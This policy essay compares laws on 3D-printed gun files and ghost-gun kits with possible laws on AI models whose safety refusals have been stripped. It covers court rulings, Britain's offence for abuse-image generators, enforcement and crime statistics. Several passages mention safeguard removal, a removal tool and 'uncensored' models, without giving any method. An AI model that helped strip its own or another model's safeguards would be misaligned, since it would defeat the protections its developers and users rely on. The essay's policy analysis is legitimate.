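In 2013 Defense Distributed, then a small group led by Texas law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether they were technical data about weapons, which nobody may export without a licence. Foreigners can download anything on a public website, so the department treated posting a file as exporting it. Defense Distributed complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

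Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the licence requirement censored speech. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the requirement during the case, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that the group could publish the files later if the court wrongly kept them offline, but nobody could undo the harm if it wrongly allowed publication. The same reasoning would favour a government that wanted to delay a release of model weights.

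The Trump administration's State Department then reversed course and, in a settlement signed in June 2018, agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its gun files and to pay it nearly $40,000. The files went online in late July, and within days Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the permission at the request of a group of states. In November 2019 he ruled the permission unlawful, partly because the department had not explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous. The government later moved control of such files to the Commerce Department, whose rules require a licence to post a file online if it is ready to load into a machine that makes a frame or receiver.

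### New Jersey's ban on sharing

The federal rules concern exports, so some states passed laws about sharing files inside the country. The Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop sharing gun files in 2018, and the legislature then made distribution a crime. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered manufacturer. It applies to free sharing as well as sales. It also bans printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence, but does not punish merely having the file. In New South Wales, Australia, possessing such a file is a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

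Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, writes that the company adapted by taking the files off its website and, for a few months, posting them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In 2020 it put the files back online with a screening system that blocks New Jersey residents without a federal gun licence and anyone outside the United States. The law therefore changed the behaviour of a known company that wanted to avoid prosecution. It had no effect on copies already in circulation, and Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) mentions millions of downloads.

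### When code counts as speech

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the New Jersey law mainly under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In such a case, a court first asks whether the amendment covers the activity. If it does, the court asks whether the government's reasons justify the restriction.

Three federal appeals courts had considered whether computer code is expressive around 2000. In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that the source code of a professor's encryption program, the version that people write and read, was expressive. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas exactly and to check one another's work. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion about source code in general, comparing it to a musical score, which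 most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

The third case, *Corley* (2001), concerned a program that bypassed the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate through code, even through object code, the version meant for machines. But it upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

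In February 2026 Krause and two other Third Circuit judges agreed that code can be speech but refused to assume that it always is. Krause rejected the comparison with music because code, unlike a score, can carry out a task. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. Nobody has a free-speech right to teach it that way. She added that a law against distributing ransomware doesn't automatically violate the Constitution.

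Under her test, a court must consider the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint gave too little of this information. The company listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add details, but it declined.

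The court therefore never decided whether a working gun file is speech. Everytown Law, which had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, overstates the result in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) draws a nearly opposite lesson, that technology companies now have a better chance of protection for code if they can show it is expressive.

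Krause also rejected the argument that "may be used" was too vague. Whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and juries routinely decide difficult questions of fact. This part of the ruling helps legislators who define a banned file by its function.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. It argues that courts should treat code as covered by the First Amendment and consider its function only when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. If a court decides at the outset that the code is not covered, it never examines those reasons. The company also says that its files do nothing by themselves, since a person still needs software, a machine, materials and judgement to make a gun.

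The Court could take the case without deciding any of this, because the petitioners also ask whether New Jersey's federal court should have sent the case back to Texas. The Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the justices requested a response. As of 2 December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

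### California's suit against publishers

California is testing a similar law against people who show less interest in screening. In February 2026 the state and San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, which publish printable gun designs. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) accuses them of giving unlicensed Californians files for guns, conversion devices and large magazines. They allegedly also publish printing guides, sell merchandise, ask for donations and run a system in which designers test new guns and submit them for release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names three individuals.

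The suit is civil, but since January 2026 it has also been a crime in California to facilitate the unlawful manufacture of guns. A prosecutor can base such a charge on everything a publisher does to help, including its guides and testing, and not just on the file.

Within days, CTRLPew sued California's officials in Florida, where it is based. It describes its guides, photographs and design files as "expressive works and technical instructions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). Calling them "technical instructions" may hurt its case under Krause's test. A federal judge in Florida found the test persuasive and refused CTRLPew temporary protection on 27 February, again because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts.

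CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) followed in May and had five plaintiffs. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) stresses that neither website is hosted in California and that Gatalog's files are free to anyone on the video-sharing site Odysee. If California wins, it can probably make these defendants block Californians. But anyone abroad could still post the same files, much as a foreign host could offer a modified model.

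### Bans on home-made guns and how cases come to light

Several states punish the home builder as well as the publisher. Maryland has banned the possession of most guns without serial numbers since March 2023. California and New Jersey forbid people to print guns without a manufacturer's licence, and Virginia passed a law against guns without serial numbers in 2026. Courts may not uphold all of these bans. A federal judge blocked parts of Delaware's ban in 2022, and Judge O'Connor's 2026 ruling on the federal rule also treated making a gun for personal use as a constitutional right.

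Federal figures suggest that investigators rarely find a home workshop on its own. Of the gun-trafficking investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021 and had closed by March 2023, 316 of 9,708 (3.3%) involved privately made firearms, and 104 of those involved no other guns. ATF knew how the guns were trafficked in 299 of the 316 cases. Of these, 64% involved private individuals dealing without a licence, 63% involved unlicensed making, and online marketplaces and social media were each involved in about 12%. These figures cover only trafficking, so they would miss a hobbyist who never sold a gun, and they end before recoveries reached their 2022 and 2023 levels.

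One prosecution described by ATF began in October 2021, when agents and a Wisconsin drug task force started investigating a man with a felony record who was selling home-made guns and trading them for methamphetamine. In his basement they found several 3D printers, memory cards holding gun designs, conversion devices and a plastic .22 pistol. An airport metal detector failed to detect the pistol, and this was the first time American police had documented seizing such a gun. The man pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon and to possessing an unregistered weapon of a type that owners must register. He received 46 months in prison.

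The other case began when counter-terrorism police in Columbus, Ohio, were investigating violent racism among current and former members of the Ohio National Guard. Social-media posts led them to two men who appeared to be making and selling guns. One admitted to selling at least six receivers and four finished guns. The search of his home helped agents get a warrant to search a place the second man controlled, where they found home-made guns, a conversion device and a bomb. The second man pleaded guilty to charges that included unlicensed dealing and possessing a machine gun, and was sentenced to 71 months in prison.

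Both investigations started with activity visible outside the home, such as sales or public posts. Prosecutors did not charge the Wisconsin man or the second Ohio man with having design files. They relied on a criminal record, sales or possession of weapons.

Local police records are also consistent with officers finding most privately made firearms when they stop, arrest or search someone for another reason. Of the 54,722 that police recovered and reported in 2022 and 2023, about half were in cases labelled as possession of a weapon, a weapon offence or possession by a felon, while 475 were in homicide cases and 309 in traffic cases. The labels don't record how police found each gun. Police are probably less likely to find modified models this way, because someone can use one to commit fraud without carrying it outside.

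### Whether weights are speech

No court is known to have decided whether model weights are speech. One argument for protecting them is that researchers use them to study how a model represents language, check the developer's claims and build on the work, much as cryptographers did with encryption code. *Corley* held that the First Amendment covers object code, even though few people can read it. Weights also do nothing until someone runs them with other software, and Defense Distributed says the same of its gun files. People also use language models to write, so restricting the models could resemble restricting printing presses.

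The argument against treating weights as speech is that training software sets them, rather than a person, and even the developer can't read them as a statement. Most people who download a model want to run it. Krause thought gun files had more in common with navigational charts, which other courts had treated as products because people rely on them like a compass, and weights seem to fit that comparison at least as well. At an early stage of the Character Technologies case, the Florida judge was not prepared to hold that even a chatbot's output was speech.

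The answer may vary with what someone publishes. A research paper on how to suppress refusals is plainly speech. The free removal tool is source code that other programmers read and improve, so *Junger* would cover it and Krause's test might. A modified model uploaded without explanation has the weakest claim to protection as speech, though the claim would be stronger if a university released the same weights with a paper on how they work.

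Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, a court could uphold a restriction on them. In *Corley* the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and to avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. Restrictions on gun files suit that test because the government's concern is the printed object. A language model produces text, so a judge might see a law against models that will discuss forbidden subjects as a rule about content, which has to pass a far stricter test. A law that targeted a model's use in a particular crime would be easier to defend.

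### Britain's offence for image generators

Britain has come closest to banning a kind of modified model. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. The Act also criminalises possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The term includes programs, electronic information and services, so it can cover a model's weights or an online image generator. The maximum sentence is five years.

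The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models. Abuse images were already illegal, but the models used to make them were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

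Parliament passed the Act on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, says only some provisions took effect on 29 June. Ministers choose the start date for most of the others. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this offence as not in force on 25 August, and prosecutors can't use it until ministers bring it into force.

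The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The words "made or adapted" in the Act exclude the developer of a general image model, who did not make it for abuse even if somebody could use it that way. Training images, a file name or a sales page may prove an offender's purpose. A model adapted to make adult pornography without any filter is a harder case, because it would also make abuse images more readily. A court would have to decide whether "facilitating" covers such a model.

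Someone who receives a generator unasked has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator, Ofcom, and people working to prevent or investigate crime. The accused has to prove each of these defences. A host that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out.

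Safety testers needed a separate defence because a developer that checks whether its model can produce abuse images may create one, which is itself a crime. Hanson (2025) proposed this defence in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, and it also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can now authorise organisations to test models. According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, authorised testers would face safety conditions and might be fined for breaking them. A researcher without authorisation would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence and prove that it applied.

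Another section of the Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, creates a similar offence of making, adapting or supplying tools that produce fake intimate images.

An American version would face constitutional limits that Britain doesn't have. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, but under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) people can't be punished merely for possessing obscene material privately at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, but let charges of making and distributing them proceed. The government appealed the dismissal.

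### Banning a purpose or banning a type of model

A legislature could extend the British approach to other crimes. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already punishes people who make or adapt a program or data intending someone to use it for hacking. This could cover a model built to break into computers. The alternative is to ban every model without safeguards, whatever its purpose.

| Person | Ban based on a criminal purpose | Ban on any model without safeguards |
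|---|---|---|
| Offender who trains an image model on abuse images | Covered | Covered |
| Fraudster who downloads a general "uncensored" model | Covered only if someone made the model for fraud | Covered |
| Fraudster who talks an unmodified model into helping | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company that weakens refusals by accident | Not covered | Covered, unless the law requires intent |
| Novelist or security tester who uses a modified model | Not covered | Covered |
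| Researcher who removes safeguards to measure the danger | Usually not covered | Covered, unless exempt |

The wider ban would apply to many people with no criminal intent for each criminal it stopped. 10a Labs classed only a quarter of the applications built on modified models as explicitly malicious. Without an exemption, the ban would also have criminalised the best-known studies of safeguard removal, including OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss. A licence for researchers would help large laboratories more than students or independent testers, who have found many of the flaws.

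The wider ban would also be hard to define. One popular base model never had refusal training, and in Sokhansanj's tests even unmodified models complied with about a fifth of unsafe requests. A law could set a maximum rate of compliance on a standard list of prompts, but ordinary users can't run such a test before they download a model. New Jersey's test for a gun file is much simpler, because it depends on whether the file can program a printer to make a gun part.

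The purpose-based ban has the opposite weakness, because it is hard to enforce against people who edit a model directly. It works for image generators because the training data often reveals what the maker wanted, as it would for a language model trained on hundreds of millions of tokens about dangerous viruses. A direct edit leaves no such evidence, since the same edit lets a model discuss nerve agents, write violent fiction and answer a doctor's question about overdoses. Prosecutors would need messages or advertisements to show which of these the maker wanted, and most people who publish modified models describe them only as uncensored.

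### Finding an offence on a private computer

Police can find abuse images on a device by comparing its files with known ones. The UK government says a phone can be checked in about 15 seconds against a database of millions of files from earlier investigations. The Act lets border officers require travellers to unlock their devices if they reasonably suspect that the devices contain such material. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with the owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. But the scan misses any image that isn't already in the database.

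It would miss most modified models for the same reason. Police could list the exact files of popular ones, but compressing a model or changing a single weight produces a file that no longer matches the list. Fingerprints based on the weights would identify the base model but not show whether the safeguards were gone. To check, an officer would have to run the model and make harmful requests. Testing an image generator this way could mean creating illegal images.

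A government could try to search everyone's devices automatically instead. In 2021 Apple announced a system to check photographs for known abuse images before they left a customer's phone. Security researchers objected that governments could make the company search for other things, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A scanner for modified models would have to go further, inspecting programs that people run privately and assessing what they might produce.

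American police normally need a warrant to search a computer or, since *Riley v. California* (2014), the phone of someone they arrest. To get a warrant, they must show probable cause to believe that the device holds evidence of a crime. An advertisement for a fraud model, an undercover purchase or a payment record might be enough. A download record is weaker evidence because it may identify only an internet connection shared by a household.

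Under a ban on all models without safeguards, such records would also identify far too many people. Even if each user accounted for 100 of the 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj counted, there would be 431,000 suspects worldwide, most of whom had probably harmed nobody. Police would have to choose a few to investigate, and the choice could easily depend on a person's politics or on whether they had annoyed local officers. Each search would expose everything else on the computer too, including private conversations with the model about health, work or family.

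A possession offence would mostly give prosecutors an extra charge against people police had already arrested for something else, as often seems to happen with ghost guns. The extra charge may be worth having for abuse-image generators, which have almost no lawful use. For general language models, a legislature could punish only people who supply a model knowing that the buyer plans a crime, or who advertise it for criminal use. Those offences leave evidence outside the home, so police would have little reason to search the computers of people who had only downloaded a model.

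## What the firearm measures reduced

Kit rules, possession bans and lawsuits arrived within a few years of one another, and their supporters say they worked. That could mean that companies sold fewer kits, that police recovered fewer home-made guns, that those guns made up a smaller share of all guns recovered, or that fewer people were shot. There is good evidence that sales fell, and that recoveries fell in the worst-affected places. The evidence on shootings is much weaker.

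### Sales of kits

Kit companies don't publish their sales, so the evidence comes mainly from what happened to the sellers. Polymer80, the largest, closed in 2024. David Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, told The Trace that sales dropped sharply once the federal rule required serial numbers and background checks. The rule still let anyone who could legally own a gun buy a kit and finish it at home, so hobbyists had no reason to stop buying. Pucino concludes that they were never the kit companies' main market.

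His conclusion goes a little too far. Some hobbyists object on principle to any record of what they own, and lawsuits drove out sellers who might have supplied the others. But many kits took less than half an hour to assemble, so the pleasure of building can't have been the whole attraction.

Lower sales can reduce crime even if most buyers meant no harm. Mark Kraft, a retired ATF agent, told The Trace that burglars steal guns, so a smaller supply leaves fewer for criminals to get. The effect takes time, though, because the guns people have already built still work. Baltimore's police commissioner expects removing them from the city to take years.

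### The national count

ATF's national figures come from police reports of recovered guns. They include conversion devices, which the table also shows separately from 2019.

| Year | Privately made firearms reported | Conversion devices among them | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | Not shown here | Not shown here |
| 2018 | 2,648 | Not shown here | Not shown here |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
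| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total rose almost 17-fold in six years, but the number of home-made guns in circulation probably rose by less. ATF attributes the increase partly to police getting better at recognising home-made guns. Many kit pistols look like factory ones, and officers in about 18,000 police agencies have to tell them apart. Suppose police recovered 20,000 home-made guns in each of two years, but identified and reported 30% of them in the first year and 60% in the second. The count would double from 6,000 to 12,000, even though police recovered the same number of guns.

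The figures can be odd. North Dakota, for example, reported 17 privately made firearms in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two, more than Arizona or Massachusetts. Nearly all of them seem to have been conversion devices, since ATF counted 980 of those in the state between 2019 and 2023.

The national total rose by only 1% in 2023, the first full year of the federal rule, but this is weak evidence that the rule worked. Growth had already slowed from 127% in 2021 to 41% in 2022, when the rule was in force for only the last four months. The count might also have levelled off because most agencies willing to report were already doing so. On the other hand, better reporting could have hidden a real fall.

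The count in the table's last column, which excludes conversion devices, fell by 11% in 2023. This figure is approximate because ATF's breakdown by weapon type lists fewer conversion devices for 2022 and 2023 than its yearly figures do. Still, it suggests that the total stayed flat because the number of home-made guns fell while the number of conversion devices doubled.

### California's decline

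California has better records, because state law has long required police to report every gun they recover in connection with a suspected crime. The figures below come from the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026). The last column is a share of all recovered guns, including antiques and factory guns with their serial numbers removed.

| Year | Ghost guns | Guns with serial numbers | Ghost guns as a share of all recovered guns |
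|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,593 | 42,822 | 3.4% |
| 2020 | 5,579 | 44,271 | 10.7% |
| 2021 | 10,969 | 47,221 | 18.1% |
| 2022 | 10,194 | 46,752 | 17.2% |
| 2023 | 8,471 | 46,978 | 14.7% |
| 2024 | 8,345 | 47,617 | 14.4% |
| 2025 | 6,940 | 46,288 | 12.6% |

Police recovered 37% fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2021, but only 2% fewer guns with serial numbers. If police had just been making fewer arrests and searches, both should have fallen by similar proportions, so something changed for ghost guns in particular. Police still recovered more than four times as many ghost guns in 2025 as in 2019.

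Published accounts of the decline give different percentages, mostly because they measure different things. Statewide, recoveries of ghost guns fell by 23% from 2021 to 2023, and recoveries of all guns without serial numbers fell by 21%. The Trace reports a 28% decline, but for the city of Los Angeles between 2022 and 2023. Giffords' *Leadership in the Storm* reports a 4% rise from 2021 to 2022, based on an older count. The state has since removed duplicates, which arose when an agency logged the same gun once as a crime gun and again as evidence. This may explain why its current figures show a fall over the same period.

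The timing of the fall in recoveries fits a restriction on sales reasonably well. Quarterly recoveries peaked at 2,894 in the third quarter of 2021 and were still at 2,755 in the second quarter of 2022. California's main law on unfinished frames took effect on 30 June 2022, and the federal rule followed eight weeks later. The steepest quarterly fall came between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention. The two measures took effect too close together to tell how much each contributed.

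California's earlier requirement that people who made guns at home apply for serial numbers seems to have done much less. Between 2018 and 2023, the state received applications for 7,784 guns, while police recovered 37,064 ghost guns. Recoveries rose almost sevenfold between 2019 and 2021, while the requirement was in force. The comparison is somewhat unfair because gun buying of every kind surged during the pandemic, but the state got better results once it put duties on sellers.

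It is harder to explain why recoveries barely changed in 2024, then fell by 17% in 2025. Polymer80 closed between the two, but many other things happened then too. Late reports may also raise the 2025 total slightly, as they have raised the 2023 total by just under 2%.

Some ghost guns also carry fake serial numbers, and police may record these as factory guns. Owners had more reason to add fake numbers once California banned most unmarked guns, so part of the fall in recorded ghost guns could be due to this misrecording. Recoveries of guns with serial numbers didn't rise, which suggests that adding fake numbers was not widespread, but doesn't rule it out.

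The state's estimate of what it prevented is too high. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California’s Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026) suggests that police might have recovered tens of thousands more ghost guns from 2023 to 2025 if the earlier growth had continued, but recoveries could not have kept doubling. If they had doubled every year after 2021, police would have recovered about 175,000 ghost guns in 2025, three times the number of guns of all kinds that they actually recovered.

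### Baltimore and other cities

Baltimore police recovered about a dozen ghost guns in 2018, more than 500 in 2022 and 309 in 2024 (Dwyer and See, 2025, *Crackdown on do-it-yourself firearm kits is curbing ghost guns. Will it last?*). The Trace reports a 25% fall from 2022 to 2023, but its counts, 516 and 347, give a fall of 33%. Daniel Webster, a gun-policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University who wrote an expert report in Baltimore's lawsuit against Polymer80, stressed how abruptly the trend had reversed.

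Baltimore's experience isn't enough to identify which measure caused the striking reversal, because several overlapped. Maryland restricted sales of unmarked frames in June 2022, the federal rule took effect that August, and the state's ban on possession followed in March 2023. The city was also suing kit sellers during this period.

Recoveries fell less in other cities between 2022 and 2023, from 436 to 400 in New York, from 575 to 526 in Philadelphia and from 500 to 407 in Washington. Pittsburgh had one of the largest percentage falls, from 54 to 21, though a few arrests can make a big difference to numbers that small.

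These cities are not a random sample. The Trace asked a dozen police departments for data, and several did not track ghost guns. It took other figures, including those for Washington and Pittsburgh, from a brief in which 20 cities urged the Supreme Court to uphold the federal rule. Those cities had all had a surge, and unusually high numbers often fall without any new policy. Cities where recoveries were still rising would also have been less useful as evidence in the brief.

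Outside California, the number of privately made guns reported may also have fallen slightly in 2023, though the state and federal databases don't match well enough to be sure. The national total, which includes conversion devices, rose by 258 that year while California's own count fell by about 1,700, so the rest of the country must have reported roughly 2,000 more privately made firearms than in 2022. Conversion devices more than account for that increase.

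### State laws and gun homicide

The most direct attempt to measure lives saved is a Duke University thesis. Newman (2025), in *Tracking the Untraceable*, studied nine states that required serial numbers or background checks for gun parts: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, New Jersey, New York and Washington. She used yearly homicide rates from 2013 to 2023 and a standard statistical model:

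gun homicide rate = state effect + year effect + β × law + error.

The state effect accounts for some states always being more violent than others. The year effect accounts for changes that all nine states shared, such as the pandemic surge. The law variable is 0 before a state's law took effect, 1 afterwards, and a fraction for the year it took effect. The coefficient β is the change in the homicide rate associated with the law.

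Newman estimated a fall of 1.28 gun homicides per 100,000 people a year, or 29.9% of the average before the laws. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.40 to a fall of 0.15. Homicides without guns rose by 0.22 per 100,000, or 13.8%. Total homicides fell by 18.3%, a result just short of statistical significance. When she left out Nevada, where the figures varied widely from year to year, the estimated fall in gun homicides grew to 36.1%.

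The study's design can't support Newman's claim that this is strong evidence the laws reduced killings, because all nine states passed a law, leaving no comparison group that never did. Six of the laws took effect between October 2021 and June 2022, just as the pandemic surge in killings was ending. By 2023 all nine states had their laws, so the only comparison for those six was with Connecticut, New Jersey and Washington, which had acted in 2018 and 2019. If killings fell more slowly in those three for an unrelated reason, the model would count the difference as an effect of the newer laws. With only nine states, the usual method also tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

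The estimate also seems too large. In California, the state with by far the most ghost guns, they made up at least 18% of the guns police recovered from homicides in 2021. Even if the law had prevented all of those killings, and no killer had found another weapon, gun homicides would have fallen by about 18%. A 30% fall across nine states must include other causes, unless police had overlooked a great many ghost guns.

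Newman accepts that the estimate is implausibly large and suggests that the lower end of the interval, a fall of about 4%, is more credible. That may well be closer to the truth, but the interval gives no reason to prefer its lower end. Newman also suggests that killings without guns rose because some killers switched weapons. The rise could equally mean that the model was picking up differences between the states that had nothing to do with ghost guns.

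Her separate look at trends in California found no clear link between ghost guns and killings. If ghost guns had been driving killings, the state's gun homicide rate should have risen relative to the national rate between 2017 and 2021. Relative to the national rate, it fell until 2019 and then rose only slightly. The rate among young people, who can't buy handguns from dealers and might turn to kits, also fell relative to the overall rate from 2019 to 2021.

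### Recoveries and deaths in California's counties

A study by Jemar Bather, Diana Silver and colleagues compared counties instead of states. NYU GPH's *New Research* (2026), a summary from New York University's School of Global Public Health, reports that the team matched ghost-gun recoveries in California from 2014 to 2023 with gun deaths in the following year. The study found no significant link with gun homicides or gun deaths overall, but it did find one with gun suicides. For every 20 ghost guns recovered per 100,000 people, the gun suicide rate was 6.4% higher the next year. Twenty per 100,000 is a large number, since the statewide rate peaked at about 28 in 2021.

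An earlier draft of the study, *Ghost Gun Recovery and Firearm Deaths in California, 2014-2023*, reported a 5% rise in all gun deaths for the same number of recoveries, with an interval from 2% to 8%, but that link was no longer significant in the published version. The draft adjusted for how urban each county was and how segregated it was by income and race, but its abstract mentions no adjustment for policing or other kinds of gun ownership.

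A link between ghost guns and suicide is plausible, because someone in a crisis can quickly get a kit sold without a waiting period. But the researchers stress that they found an association in a single state, according to MindSite News' *Ghost Guns, Made at Home on 3-D Printers* (2026). Counties with higher gun ownership overall might have both more ghost guns and more suicides.

The lack of a link with homicide doesn't prove that ghost guns are harmless, either. Recoveries depend on how hard police look, which obscures any connection with killings. A killer may also use a ghost gun in place of a stolen pistol, in which case the ghost gun is involved in the death but the number of deaths stays the same. The study measured recoveries, so it did not test any law.

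### How much of the fall in killings ghost guns could explain

California's gun homicide rate fell by 35% between 2021 and 2024, to its lowest level since federal records began in 1968. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention partly credits the state's controls on ghost guns. The office is part of the state justice department, which co-sponsored some of the gun laws that the office praises in its report.

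Ghost guns made up about 18% of the guns recovered from homicides in 2021, and recoveries of ghost guns fell by 24% over the next three years. If killings with ghost guns fell at the same rate, and none of the killers used another gun instead, gun homicides would have fallen by roughly 4% (0.18 × 0.24) as a result. That reduction is worthwhile, but other causes would still explain most of the 35% fall. The true effect would be larger if police had missed many ghost guns, and smaller if some killers switched to other guns.

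There are many other possible causes. Killings fell across the country after 2021, including in states without ghost gun laws. California also paid for outreach workers who try to stop retaliatory shootings, used court orders to remove guns from dangerous people more often, and passed over 100 gun-related laws under Governor Newsom.

The office replies that homicides without guns stayed roughly level, so a general decline in violence can't explain the improvement. This is a fair point against explanations based on the economy or overall crime. But the pandemic surge was also mainly in shootings, so its end would mainly reduce shootings. The comparison also doesn't distinguish the effect of ghost-gun laws from that of the state's other gun policies.

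A better test would compare monthly recoveries and shootings before and after the federal rule, in states that already had strict laws and in states that had none. If the rule reduced either, the drop should have been larger in states where it was the only restriction.

### Where makers and buyers went

Some people who could no longer buy a kit will have found another source. People whom a background check would have stopped are the most likely to try. Nationally, people under 25 made up 33% of those caught with privately made firearms from 2017 to 2021, where police recorded an age, and 39% in 2022 and 2023. Many of these guns predated the rule, so the figures don't show that young people evaded it, but there is also no sign in them that the rule had yet stopped young people from getting ghost guns.

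3D printing is the most obvious alternative to kits, but California's officials give no count of printed guns. ATF improved its reporting system in August 2024 so that police could record printed guns more easily. Before then, a rise in printed guns could have gone largely unnoticed in the national total. Kraft told The Trace that the law had clearly affected some types of ghost gun "but not all of them".

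Legislators are already responding to changes in what builders buy. California's SB 704 will require background checks and sale records for gun barrels, which people who print a frame often buy ready-made. The law is a second attempt to find a part to regulate that every builder needs, and it will work only until builders can make a good barrel at home.

The growth in conversion devices is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems. Police reported 658 in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023, a rise of 784%. But a conversion device doesn't replace a kit, since its owner still needs a pistol to put it in. Reports were also rising before the federal rule. They increased tenfold from 2020 to 2021, though the 2020 count had dipped to 148, which ATF does not explain.

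The market for conversion devices looks separate from the kit market, though it grew at the same time, probably helped by some of the same printers and websites. If lost kit sales had driven people to conversion devices, California should have had a great many of them, but it accounted for only 305 of the 11,088 reported from 2019 to 2023, compared with 1,942 in Florida.

Home-made gun production may have shifted somewhat from pistols to rifles. Recoveries of handguns without serial numbers in California fell by 42% between 2021 and 2025, while recoveries of rifles and shotguns without them rose by 7%. These figures include antiques and guns with their numbers removed, so they are only a rough guide to home-made guns. Pistol kits may instead have been easier to suppress, since they came from a few large sellers.

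Other buyers may have switched to factory-made guns, which have serial numbers. Of the guns that police recovered in California in 2023 and ATF traced to a dealer, 46% came from dealers in other states, especially Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The number of recovered guns with serial numbers hardly changed after 2021, even though gun killings fell by a third. That number might have fallen further if nobody had switched from ghost guns.

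A switch from home-made to factory guns is a partial success because police can trace factory guns, but it may not prevent any shootings. Whether the switch counts as a gain therefore depends on whether the aim is to trace guns or to save lives.

### A simple model of net reduction

A short formula helps to keep these effects apart:

net reduction = share of supply under control × fraction stopped × (1 − displacement).

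The share under control is the part of the supply that a measure covers. The fraction stopped is how much of that part the measure blocks. Displacement is the proportion of blocked makers or buyers who get the product another way.

In the ownership survey by Fletcher and colleagues, about 66% of home-made guns came from kits or unfinished frames. Suppose that a rule stops 80% of those sales and that half of the people it stops find another source. The net reduction in home-made guns is then 0.66 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or about 26%. The 80% and the half are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The table shows how the net reduction changes with these two values.

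| Displacement | Net reduction if the rule stops 80% of covered sales | Net reduction if it stops 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 26% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 75% | 13% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% | 3% |

A measure can still have a net effect when many of the people it stops find another source. With the rule stopping 80% of covered sales, more than 81% of those people would have to do so before the net reduction fell below 10%. Critics are right that a determined person can always print a gun, but they would need to show that most former kit buyers do.

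The 66% comes from gun owners willing to answer a survey. Kits probably had a larger share among guns used in crime, at least before 2022. If the share was 90%, the same assumptions give a net reduction of 36%. The similar 37% fall in California's recoveries is little support for this estimate, because the other two inputs are guesses and the formula describes only new guns, while police also recover old ones.

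Guns already in circulation delay the effect of a cut in new supply. If 30% of the home-made guns in circulation would normally be less than two years old, a 26% cut in new supply would reduce the total by only about 8% after two years. California's recoveries fell faster than that, so either the home-made guns used in crime are newer than most, or the controls cut new supply by more than 26%, or other causes contributed.

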